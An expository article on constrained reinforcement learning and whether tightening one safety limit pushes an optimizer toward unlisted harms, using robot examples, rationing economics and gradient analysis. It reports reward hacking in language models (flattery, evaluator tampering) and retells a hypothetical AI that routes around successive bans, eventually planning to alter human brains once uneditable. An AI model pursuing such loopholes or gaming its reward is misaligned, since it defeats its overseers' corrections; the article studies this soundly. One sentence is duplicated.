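# Whether tightening one safety constraint pushes optimization pressure into unconstrained dimensions

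## What it means to tighten a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. A safety constraint requires the program to keep a specified harm below a set amount while it does this. Tightening the constraint means lowering that amount. Designers who do this usually hope to make the system safer overall. One worry is that the program, still maximizing its score, could make up for the lost score by causing more of some other harm that nobody limited.

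### A robot with a collision limit

In a robot that delivers parcels in a town, the *agent* is the program that steers it. At each step, the agent observes a state (where the robot is and who is nearby) and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The designers give each step a number called the *reward*, such as points for each parcel delivered, with more points for speed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

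The designers also want the robot not to hit people. They could subtract points for each collision, but Bista warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that an agent may still choose a collision with a 100-point penalty if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere. Alternatively, they could count collisions in a separate number, the *cost*, and require the expected total cost to stay within a *budget*.

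Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot has two routes. The high street earns 10 points per delivery and causes 0.5 collisions on average. The back lane earns 6 points and causes 0.1. With a budget of 0.3 collisions per delivery, the robot does best by taking each route half the time, which earns an average of 8 points per delivery. If the designers cut the budget to 0.2, the robot has to take the back lane three times out of four, and its average falls to 7.

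### The constrained problem

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and the standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman had engineering problems in mind, where a single controller has to keep delays and losses down and throughput up, and the book's approach is to optimize one of these quantities while holding the others to limits. For a policy π, write J_R(π) for the expected total reward and J_Ck(π) for the expected total of the k-th cost, usually with later steps discounted. The problem is then

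$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1,\dots,K,$$

where d_k is the budget for cost k. Tightening constraint k means lowering d_k.

The budgets apply to averages, so a robot that meets a budget of 0.3 collisions may still collide several times on a given day. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step and which engineers often enforce with a separate filter on the agent's actions. They also credit Altman with showing that the best policy in a finite CMDP may have to randomize, as the robot does when it splits its deliveries between two streets. The formula contains only K costs, so anything the designers did not write down as a cost or a reward has no influence on which policy is best.

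### The price of a collision

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn each limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* combines reward and costs in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \,\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\bigr), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Each λ_k is a *Lagrange multiplier*. For fixed multipliers, maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ_k subtracted from the reward for every unit of cost k. Training normally raises λ_k while cost k is over budget and lowers it while cost k is under budget.

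In the robot's town, the right penalty, or multiplier, is 10 points per collision. At that penalty the high street is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points and the lane 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, and the half-and-half mixture is among its best policies. The multiplier also measures how much reward the robot loses when the limit is tightened. Cutting the budget by 0.1 collisions lost it 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the general result in *Convex Optimization*, showing that where the best achievable value changes smoothly with the limit, the multiplier is its rate of change. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price.

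All of this requires the penalized problem and the constrained problem to have the same optimal value, which is false for many optimization problems. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that it holds for CMDPs when rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit. Their proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Rewards and costs are linear in those frequencies, and any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so the penalty per unit of cost cannot fall as the budget shrinks. In a town with many routes, the robot first eliminates the collisions it can avoid with little loss of reward, and avoiding the last few loses the most reward.

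Now suppose the budget had been 0.6. The robot would take the high street every time, cause 0.5 collisions per delivery and never come near the limit. A constraint with room left over like this is *slack*. A constraint is *binding* if it changes the best policy, so that relaxing it would raise the reward. The formal statement is *complementary slackness*: at the optimum,

$$\lambda_k^* \,\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi^*) - d_k\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

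For each constraint k, either the agent uses up the whole budget d_k or the multiplier λ_k is zero. At the optimum the Lagrangian equals the reward alone, so the terms λ_k(d_k − J_Ck) add up to zero. None of them can be negative, so each one is zero.

Slightly tightening a slack constraint changes nothing. If the robot's budget is cut from 0.6 to 0.55, the old policy is still allowed, and it is still the best because a lower budget never admits new policies. The shadow price jumps to 10 only when the budget falls below 0.5. An experimenter who tightens a slack constraint and sees no other harm rise has therefore learned very little about displacement.

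One has to check whether a given constraint binds. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a constrained learner with an unconstrained one on several simulated robot tasks. In some tasks, the unconstrained learner learned a safe policy anyway. In quadrotor flight and a version of air hockey, it kept breaking the limits and performed better as a result. Whether a constraint binds can also change during a single training run. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes training an adjustment to a language model's internal activity so that the model refuses harmful requests more firmly, under a constraint that protects the adjustment's intended effect on behavior. The model easily met this constraint at first, and the constraint began to bind only after training had given up some of the intended effect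 in exchange for stronger refusal.

### Three ways of being stricter

People use "tighter safety" to mean at least three different changes to training, and evidence about one does not apply to the others without an argument.

In the strict sense, tightening a constraint means lowering its budget, d_k, while keeping the same cost functions. This shrinks the set of allowed policies, and if the constraint binds, the agent has to find a new policy within the smaller set.

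Adding a constraint on a cost that someone already records amounts to lowering its budget from infinity to a finite number. Usually nobody was recording the cost, so the designers first have to notice the harm and write a cost function for it. The new constraint can still push the agent towards another harm, but it leaves one fewer harm without a limit.

With a **fixed penalty weight**, the designers set no budget. They subtract w points per collision and tighten the constraint by raising w by hand. In the robot's town, raising w from 2 to 9 has no effect because the high street still scores higher. Raising it from 9 to 11 sends every delivery down the lane, and collisions drop from 0.5 to 0.1, skipping every budget in between. Setting w to exactly 10 does not help either, because all mixtures of the two routes then tie, including those that break the budget. The blog post *Constrained MDPs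 and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point for CMDPs in general: the constrained solution is one of the policies that maximize the reward minus the penalty, and usually one of infinitely many. This is compatible with the result of Paternain and colleagues, who show that weights and budgets trace out the same set of best trade-offs but note that no simple relation connects a weight to the constraint value it produces.

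The two approaches also respond differently when circumstances change. If high-street deliveries become worth 14 points, a robot with w fixed at 11 goes back to the high street and to 0.5 collisions. With a budget of 0.3, retraining keeps collisions at 0.3 and raises the penalty per collision to 20.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a constraint sets the level a quantity must meet, while a penalty weight only sets how that quantity trades off against the main objective. In one of their tests, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they replaced the fixed weight with a multiplier that adjusted automatically,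 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid hit the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, and that a penalty is more natural when the aim is only to discourage something.

Finding penalty weights that work gets harder when there are several harms to prevent. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven weights per requirement. With one requirement, many of the 7 runs produced a character that complied and still played well, but only 2 of 49 runs did with two requirements, and none of 343 did with three.

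If a researcher raises a weight and another harm increases, the agent may have switched to a very different policy that no modest cut in a budget would have produced.

### Unlisted harms and displacement

An *unlisted harm* is one that people care about but that appears in neither the reward nor any constraint. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes another delivery robot, which has to cross a narrow bridge where a collision may knock someone into the river. People also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the robot rescues them. Until the robot receives feedback that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, it ignores the drowning person and continues its delivery.

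That is an unlisted harm, but it is not yet displacement, because the robot would ignore the person in the water however strict its collision limit was. *Displacement* is a rise in an unlisted harm *caused by* tightening a constraint on another harm. To find it, one has to train at two budgets, d and a lower d′, hold everything else fixed, and measure the unlisted harm H under both of the resulting policies. The *displacement ratio* is

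$$\frac{H(\pi_{d'}) - H(\pi_{d})}{J_C(\pi_{d}) - J_C(\pi_{d'})},$$

the rise in the unlisted harm divided by the fall in the constrained one.

In the first robot's town, suppose the lane is narrow and the robot blocks a wheelchair user on one in five deliveries through it, but never on the high street. Cutting the collision budget from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the lane's share of deliveries from a half to three quarters, so blockages rise from 0.10 to 0.15 per delivery. The ratio of extra blockages to collisions avoided is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. If the blockages happened on the high street instead, the same cut would reduce them and the ratio would be −0.5. If the constraint is slack, tightening it changes neither collisions nor blockages, so the ratio is undefined. A ratio of 0.5 means one extra blockage for every two collisions avoided, and calling that "half the harm" assumes that a blockage is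 exactly as bad as a collision.

Displacement overlaps with the better-known problem of *reward hacking*. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for, or while damaging it. An *exploit* is one particular way of doing this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, padding and tampering with the evaluator among the forms reward hacking takes in language models.

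Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in what they compare. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. In their example, a person wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The test is so strict that, if the agent may randomize freely, a proxy passes only if it ranks all policies just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares outcomes, and counts a trained policy as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than some ordinary baseline, such as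 typical human driving.

A reward plus a list of harms to limit is a proxy, since it omits the harms not on the list. But measuring displacement means comparing two trained policies, one under the looser limit and one under the tighter. If an agent hacks its reward equally under both, there is no displacement. The tighter limit may also cause some displacement and still leave people better off, if collisions fall by more than blockages rise.

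### How strong is the claim?

The idea that tightening one constraint pushes harm elsewhere comes in three strengths, which are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that displacement *can* happen, meaning that the ratio is positive for some task, some pair of budgets and some unlisted harm. One well-controlled case with a trained agent is enough to establish this, and no number of cases without displacement refutes it.

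A stronger claim is that displacement *usually* happens. A striking case is weak evidence for this, since people tend to publish striking cases. Testing the claim requires choosing a set of tasks and harms without knowing how they will turn out, making sure the constraint binds in each, and counting how often the ratio is positive. The claim must also specify which kinds of systems it covers, because the frequency among simulated robots may be very different from the frequency among language models.

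The strongest claim is that harm is *conserved*, meaning that any reduction in the constrained harm is matched by an equal increase in other harms. On a common scale of badness, the ratios for all the unlisted harms would then always add up to one. A single case in which they add up to less would refute the claim, provided that the experimenter had measured every harm. That is feasible in a simulation whose author specified all the harms. Outside a simulation, a defender of the claim can always reply that the missing harm was not measured, so the claim is testable there only if it names in advance the harms it counts.

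## When a stricter limit raises another harm and when it lowers it

In a town with two streets, tightening the collision limit can only move the robot from one street to the other, so a harm that no constraint covers keeps moving in the same direction as the limit tightens. With three or more policies available, the same harm can rise over one range of limits and fall over the next. The reason is easier to see if we describe each policy by how the robot divides its time.

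### Policies as visiting frequencies

The visiting frequencies that Paternain and colleagues used in their proof form a policy's *occupancy measure*, written q(s,a). For problems that discount later steps, *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines q(s,a) as the expected discounted time the agent spends taking action a in state s, multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one.

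Some tables of frequencies are impossible. A robot cannot leave a bridge more often than it arrives there. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the rule for tasks with a fixed number of steps: the frequency of a state at one step equals the sum, over everything the agent might have been doing one step earlier, of how often it did that times the probability of landing in the state. The discounted version is

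$$\sum_a q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, q(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and p is the probability of moving there. Any non-negative q that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy. To recover the policy, one divides the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state, as *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does for tasks of fixed length.

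With one cost c, the constrained problem now reads

$$\max_q \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d$$

together with the flow equations. Everything in it is linear in q, which makes it a *linear program*, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. If the cost is 1 whenever the robot does something forbidden and 0 otherwise, the sum on the left is the share of its time that it spends doing the forbidden thing. Roy and colleagues restrict themselves to costs of this sort so that a designer can write a budget as a percentage.

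A harm left out of the program's objective and constraints is also linear in q. For example, if h(s,a) is the property damage from taking action a in state s, then total damage is the sum of q(s,a)h(s,a) over all states and actions, up to the same scaling.

### Moving from one policy to the next

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. With no limit on collisions, reward is highest at some corner. A collision limit cuts off part of the solid and creates new corners only where the cut crosses an edge between two old corners. So with one constraint, the robot can always maximize reward within the limit using a single deterministic policy or a mixture of two.

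In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove a general version for a broad class of problems that includes infinite state spaces: J constraints require a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies. For problems scored by long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) lowers this maximum to r + 1, where r counts only binding constraints that do not duplicate one another, so a slack limit adds no policies to the mixture.

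The robot can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each shift, or it can randomize during the shift. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves that, with K limits on long-run average costs, the robot never has to randomize in more than K states, provided that each deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. With one limit, the robot may need to randomize at only a single junction.

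Suppose that the best policy at budget d mixes A and B, that A causes more collisions, and that the constraint binds. Lowering d by a small amount shifts some of the mixture from A to B, and every linear quantity changes in proportion:

$$\frac{dJ_R}{dd} = \frac{J_R(A)-J_R(B)}{J_C(A)-J_C(B)} = \lambda, \qquad \frac{dH}{dd} = \frac{H(A)-H(B)}{J_C(A)-J_C(B)}.$$

The displacement ratio is minus the slope of H, because the ratio measures what happens when the budget falls.

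The slope of reward is the shadow price of a collision, so it is never negative and never falls as the budget shrinks. The slope of H can have either sign, and the number of times it can change sign is limited only by the number of policies the agent can switch between. Suppose a one-step task has one action per budget level, with rewards on a rising, strictly concave curve and damage figures assigned freely. As the budget falls, the agent moves along the curve from one action to the next regardless of the damage each does, so the damage can follow any pattern.

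### A robot with three policies

In this example, the delivery robot has three possible policies, with invented figures per shift. Under policy A, it drives fast along the pavement. Under policy B, it cuts across front gardens, where it meets few people but breaks fences. Under policy C, it drives very slowly along the pavement.

| Policy | Reward | Collisions | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
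| A: fast on the pavement | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B: across the gardens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| C: slow on the pavement | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only collisions have a limit. At a budget of 4 or more, the robot follows A. At a budget of 1, it follows B, because B earns 8 and the only way to average one collision without the gardens is to follow A a quarter of the time and C the rest, which earns 5.5. At a budget of 0, only C meets the limit. Between 1 and 4 the robot mixes A and B, and between 0 and 1 it mixes B and C.

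| Collision budget | Best policy | Reward | Property damage | Collisions plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | half A, half B | 9 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | B | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | half B, half C | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | C | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the budget from 4 to 1 avoids three collisions and loses 2 points of reward, so λ is 2/3. Damage rises from 0 to 5, so the displacement ratio is 5/3. If one unit of damage counts as much as one collision, the stricter limit increases total harm.

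Cutting the budget from 1 to 0 prevents one more collision and loses another 4 points, so λ is 4. But damage now falls from 5 to 0, so the displacement ratio is −5. An experimenter who compared only budgets of 4 and 0 would see no change in damage and could easily conclude that the two harms were unrelated.

The combined harm returns to its starting level of 4 only when the collision budget is down to 2/3. A designer who tightens the limit in small steps and stops when the combined harm rises would stop far too early here. The example also shows that harm need not be conserved, since the displacement ratio is not 1 on either stretch.

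Using a fixed penalty instead of a budget makes the designer's job harder. At a penalty of w per collision, the robot's net reward is 10 − 4w for A, 8 − w for B, and 4 for C, so it chooses B at every penalty between 2/3 and 4. Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 all produce the same garden-crossing robot, with the greatest combined harm of the three policies.

If damage is also forbidden, the robot can no longer use B. At a collision budget of 1, it has to mix A and C, for a reward of 5.5, which is 2.5 points lower than when damage was allowed. Cutting the collision budget then no longer increases damage to the fences, and the combined harm equals the number of collisions.

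If the designers allow 2.5 units of damage instead of none, both limits bind and the robot needs all three policies, using A for an eighth of its shifts, B for half and C for the remaining three eighths. It earns 6.75 points. The multipliers are 1.5 per collision and 0.5 per unit of damage, and each policy scores exactly 4 points after subtracting these penalties.

### Substitutes and complements

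Between A and B, breaking fences replaces hitting people as a way of delivering parcels quickly. Between B and C, the robot stops using the gardens, which removes both the last collision and all the damage. A stricter limit on one harm raises the other when the two are *substitutes* for earning reward, and lowers both when they are complements, meaning that they occur together. The same two harms can be substitutes at a loose budget and complements at a tight one, as they are for this robot.

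Economists faced the same question when governments rationed goods. The conjecture named after Tobin and Houthakker (1950), *The Effects of Rationing on Demand Elasticities*, is that a smaller ration of one good raises consumption of its unrationed substitutes and lowers demand for its complements. For example, a smaller butter ration would lead people to eat more margarine and perhaps less toast. Latham (1980), in *Quantity Constrained Demand Functions*, showed that the conjecture may fail in disequilibrium, where the ration differs from the amount people would freely buy.

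Neary and Roberts (1980), in *The theory of household behaviour under rationing*, extended the theory to such cases with the idea of a *virtual price*. This is the price at which a household free to buy any amount would choose exactly its ration. Huffman and Johnson (2000), in *Empirical Tests of Impacts of Rationing*, set out the derivation. Let good 1 have a ration X₁, and let good 2 be freely available. At the virtual price p₁, demand for good 2 is the same with or without the ration. Differentiating, with the household compensated so that its overall satisfaction stays fixed, gives

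$$\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial X_1} = \frac{\partial x_2/\partial p_1}{\partial x_1/\partial p_1}.$$

The denominator is always negative because people buy less of a good when its price rises. The sign therefore depends on whether the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for good 1 makes people buy more of good 2.

The slope formula for the robot is this equation with jumps in place of derivatives. Collisions carry no penalty for the robot until a limit binds, so λ is their virtual price. As λ passes 2/3, damage jumps by 5 and collisions drop by 3, so the slope of damage with respect to the collision budget is −5/3.

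Whitney and Mackay (1980) split a household's response to a changed ration into a substitution effect and an income effect, which depends on how far the ration is from what the household wants. A household short of butter becomes effectively poorer when the ration shrinks, so it may buy less of other things too, including margarine. Only the substitution effect applies to the robot, because it has no income to spend and losing reward does not reduce the set of routes it can take.

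Two further results do carry over, and both matter when deciding whether to limit a second harm. One is symmetry, meaning that if a price on good 1 raises demand for good 2, a price on good 2 raises demand for good 1. Suppose the designers penalize the robot 1 point per collision, so that it crosses the gardens, and then notice that it is damaging the fences. Any penalty above 0.2 points per unit of damage makes it go back to driving fast on the pavement, and collisions rise from 1 to 4.

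Rationing one good also makes demand for the rest less responsive to their own prices. With a fixed charge per collision, whatever its level, a charge of just over 0.5 per unit of damage is always enough to keep the robot out of the gardens, and often a much smaller one will do. With a hard collision budget of 1, a damage charge below 0.5 has no effect, because the budget blocks the robot's easiest way to avoid that charge, which is to hit more people.

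Huffman and Johnson tested the theory on Polish households. They treated food and housing as rationed in 1987–89 and compared 18,682 survey observations from those years with 14,303 from 1990–92, after the market reforms. Demand for the other goods was more responsive to price after the reforms, as the theory predicts, and those goods had become weaker substitutes and stronger complements for one another. The support is modest because they had to estimate the virtual prices from relative prices in Germany, and the reforms changed much more than rationing. They estimate that real household welfare fell by 75 percent over the transition.

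The size of the effect also depends on what the government rations. *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing* (2014), a study of the United Kingdom around the Second World War, found that food rationing shifted spending across unrationed goods, while rationing of other services had little effect on that spending.

In *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, Podkaminer (1984) objected to using virtual prices at all. He showed that, for one standard form of household preferences, the equations for these prices can have infinitely many solutions, or no positive ones. He preferred to solve the constrained problem directly. A milder version of this problem occurs in the robot example. At a budget of exactly 1, every λ from 2/3 to 4 is a correct price, and damage falls whether the budget goes up or down. The linear program still gives the right answer, but someone who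 measures displacement at a loose budget cannot extrapolate it past the next corner.

### Getting one price right when another is missing

When collisions and damage both matter, setting the penalty for a collision equal to the harm it does can backfire if damage is left for later. The *theory of second best*, which Lipsey and Lancaster published in 1956, explains why. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes Lancaster's recollection of the example he used, an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, the regulated firm would charge what it costs to make one more unit, but given the other monopoly, it should generally charge more.

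Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, stresses that the theorem of the second best is about optimization in general and only incidentally about markets. It concerns maximizing an objective F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the ideal point, any two variables trade off at the same rate in the objective as in the constraint. If something prevents this equality for one pair, enforcing it for the remaining pairs is generally no longer best.

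The robot has no penalty for damage. Suppose that people would give up 1 point of reward to avoid one unit of either harm. Then A is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to them, B is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and C is worth 4. If the robot loses 1 point per unit of either harm, it chooses A, the best of the three. If it loses points only for collisions, it chooses B, the worst. As long as damage goes unpenalized, the designers would do better not to penalize collisions either.

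Now suppose that each unit of harm is twice as bad. The policies are worth 2, −4 and 4, so C is best. A penalty equal to the true harm of 2 per collision still produces B. To get C, the designers have to set the penalty above 4, more than twice the true harm. So when damage is missing from the list, the best penalty for collisions may be well below or well above the true harm, and the designers can't tell which from information about collisions alone. Lipsey (2012) makes a similar general point in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with the context.

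Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, explains that the problem disappears when both the objective and the constraint are *separable*, which roughly means that they break into parts that do not affect one another. If the robot's collisions depended only on its speed and its damage only on where it parked, and neither choice affected the other, the right penalty for a collision would be the same whether or not anyone had penalized the damage. Schwarz also warns against reading the theorem as proof that approaching an ideal is usually a mistake. The theorem concerns the ratios between quantities that trade off, and it leaves open whether the best achievable state resembles the ideal in other ways.

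Some economists think the theory has little practical use. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* calls it suitable for blackboard demonstrations but unable to advance the analysis of public issues. The robot example gives this criticism some support, because calculating the right collision penalty required the damage figures for every policy, and a designer who had those figures could simply limit the damage.

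### Testing a learned policy with gradients

A neural network has too many possible policies to list, but an engineer can examine how small changes to its parameters, θ, would affect each harm. The *gradient* of a cost, ∇J_C, is the direction in parameter space that raises the cost fastest. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the cost. The same step lowers another harm H if the gradient of H points in a similar direction to ∇J_C, and raises H if it points in an opposite one. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures their alignment, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

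Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the cosine to classify pairs of constraints. They call two constraints *conflicting* if the cosine is at most −σ, *redundant* if it is at least κ, and *independent* if it lies between −η and η, with thresholds chosen by the user. In their driving example, a car has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed so that it doesn't cause congestion. For the policy they illustrate, lane-keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane-keeping and the minimum speed conflict. If the minimum speed were left out of the constraints, improving that policy's lane-keeping would tend to slow traffic. The classification holds only for the current policy, so constraints that conflict now may be redundant later in training.

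The angle is a useful warning sign, but it can have the wrong sign even for a tiny change in the budget. Training does not step straight down the collision gradient. It looks for the change that avoids collisions at the least loss of reward. At a smooth optimum, let M be the matrix that describes how quickly reward minus λ times collisions falls off as the parameters move away in each direction. Differentiating the condition for the optimum gives

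$$\frac{dH}{dd} = \frac{\nabla H^{\top} M^{-1} \nabla J_C}{\nabla J_C^{\top} M^{-1} \nabla J_C}.$$

This is the smooth version of the slope formula. The denominator is positive, but the numerator is guaranteed to have the same sign as the cosine only if the penalty is the same in every direction, so that M is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Suppose a robot has two parameters, its speed and how much it cuts across gardens. Speed raises collisions by 1 per unit and garden-crossing lowers them by 0.5, so ∇J_C = (1, −0.5). Both raise damage by 1 per unit, so ∇H = (1, 1). The cosine between these gradients is about 0.32, which suggests that avoiding collisions will also reduce damage. But if slowing down hurts task performance four times as much as an equal change in garden-crossing, M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Raising λ by one small unit then makes the robot slow down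 by 0.25 and cross gardens by 0.5 more. Collisions fall by 0.5 and damage rises by 0.25, so the displacement ratio is 0.5.

Yao and colleagues measured angles for a different purpose, to help an agent learn under several limits at once. They point out that redundant and conflicting constraints are harmless in principle, since averaging their gradients should still lead to the best policy. During learning, however, redundant constraints penalize the same behavior twice and make the agent too cautious. Conflicting constraints can keep it near its starting point, because any move away sets off one penalty or the other.

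Their remedy, *gradient shaping*, goes through the constraints in random order at each update and keeps a constraint's gradient only if it neither duplicates nor opposes one already kept. The method then picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it down according to how many constraints it dropped. Their convergence bound loosens as the method drops more constraints.

The experiments used simulated robots that earned reward for following a circle or reaching a goal. The harder tasks limited boundary crossings or collisions, moving too fast, and moving too slowly. The table gives results for two circle tasks with all three limits, averaged over four learning algorithms. It shows the cost for the most-violated constraint as a multiple of that constraint's limit.

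| Task | Method | Reward | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | All gradients added | 164 | 1.68 |
| Ball | Gradient shaping | 293 | 0.77 |
| Car | All gradients added | 22 | 2.94 |
| Car | Gradient shaping | 197 | 0.72 |

Gradient shaping improved both reward and safety, so having three limits did not make the simpler method's poor results unavoidable. A method that picked one constraint at random, without checking angles, earned more reward on the ball task with all four algorithms, but its worst cost was 1.85 to 3.66 times the limit.

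Redundancy looked different in a car task that limited only boundary crossings and high speed. When one algorithm added all the gradients, it stayed at 0.61 of its limit and earned 137 points. With gradient shaping, it slightly exceeded the limit, at 1.04, and earned 221 points.

Every harm in these experiments had its own limit, so the experiments show how constraints interfere with one another but don't test whether tightening one increases a harm that has no limit. To extend the angle test to such a harm, researchers would have to record it during training. They could then compute its gradient from the same runs they use for the gradients of the reward and the costs, even if the harm never enters the objective.

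## Why an optimizer would move to a harm nobody listed

With three policies and a damage figure for each, anyone can work out whether a stricter collision limit will send the robot across the gardens. Designers of real systems seldom have that information. They often discover a harmful policy when the system adopts it, forbid it, and then have to guess what the system will do instead. Several arguments and theorems suggest that it will do something else harmful, but most of them concern leaving a harm out of the objective, which is not quite the same as tightening a limit on a different harm.

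### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the informal argument through a story. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts looking for a new one. After they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. Once they penalize that too, the AI goes back to being helpful. Later, when nobody can edit it any more, it thinks of altering human brains so that they make their own opiates.

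In symbols, the AI in round i maximizes a utility function U_i and settles on an option X_i that people dislike. The programmers add a penalty P_i to get U_{i+1}, and the new best option looks acceptable. When the AI's range of options grows, the best option becomes X_{i+1}, which closely resembles X_i and falls just outside the penalty. The argument has four premises:

1. The banned behavior scored highly.
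2. Similar behaviors score nearly as highly.
3. Some of these similar behaviors are as harmful as the banned one, and no ban covers them.
4. The optimizer finds them.

A banned behavior usually scored highly, since designers mostly ban things that a system has done or was about to do. This assumption fails for precautionary bans. If the motorway was never the robot's best route, forbidding it is a slack constraint and changes nothing. A behavior can also come from a flaw in the search rather than a high score. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, the program may well move the queen to the left edge instead, although neither move is any good.

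Whether behaviors similar to a forbidden one score nearly as highly depends on the domain. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the center. But a designer who forbids heroin can't check every other chemical. If heroin scores highly, cocaine will tend to as well, because it serves the goal of happiness for much the same reason.

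People behave this way too. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) calls it "adjacent substitution" and describes it as common on online platforms, such as seller markets and review systems. It adds that a rule against a visible abuse can make a less visible one more valuable in an area where moderators act more slowly.

It adds that a rule against a visible abuse can make a less visible one more valuable, in an area where moderators act more slowly.

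Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did something similar in the early 1980s, when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used warships as fuel tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

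An optimizer takes the highest-scoring option left, whether or not it resembles the banned one. For example, when the designers of the three-policy robot forbade property damage, the robot went back to the pavement and alternated between driving fast and driving slowly.

The premise that harmful neighbors escape the ban is the hardest to assess. Arbital supports it by pointing out that although "poisonous" is one word, the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape that a list of examples is unlikely to capture. When designers can define exactly what they want, as with a win in chess, they don't need an endless series of patches.

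This matters for constrained reinforcement learning because a cost function usually measures an outcome. A cost that counts every collision covers every way of colliding, including ways nobody has thought of. The AI in the story gets around a ban on heroin by switching to cocaine, but the robot can't get around this cost with a new kind of collision. It can only switch to a policy that does some other kind of harm, and the similarity between heroin and cocaine is no reason to expect that.

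### Learning from a list of bans

One reply to the argument is that a system could treat its bans as examples and work out the general rule behind them. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, after another ban, a red one. A better robot would infer from the first few bans that it should not break vases. Even the ban on white vases requires some generalization, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. With enough varied bans, a system might infer quite different ones, such as a ban on locking up small children.

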